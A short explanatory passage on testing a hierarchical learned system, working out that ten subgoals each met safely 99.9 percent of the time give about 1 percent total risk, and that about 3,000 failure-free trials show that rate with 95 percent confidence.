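Engineers could try something similar with a learned upper level by requiring the lower level to reach each subgoal without harm at least 99.9 percent of the time. A plan with ten subgoals would then have a total risk of at most 1 percent. To show the 99.9 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They would have to test the kinds of subgoals that the upper level chooses, and repeat the trials whenever either level changed.
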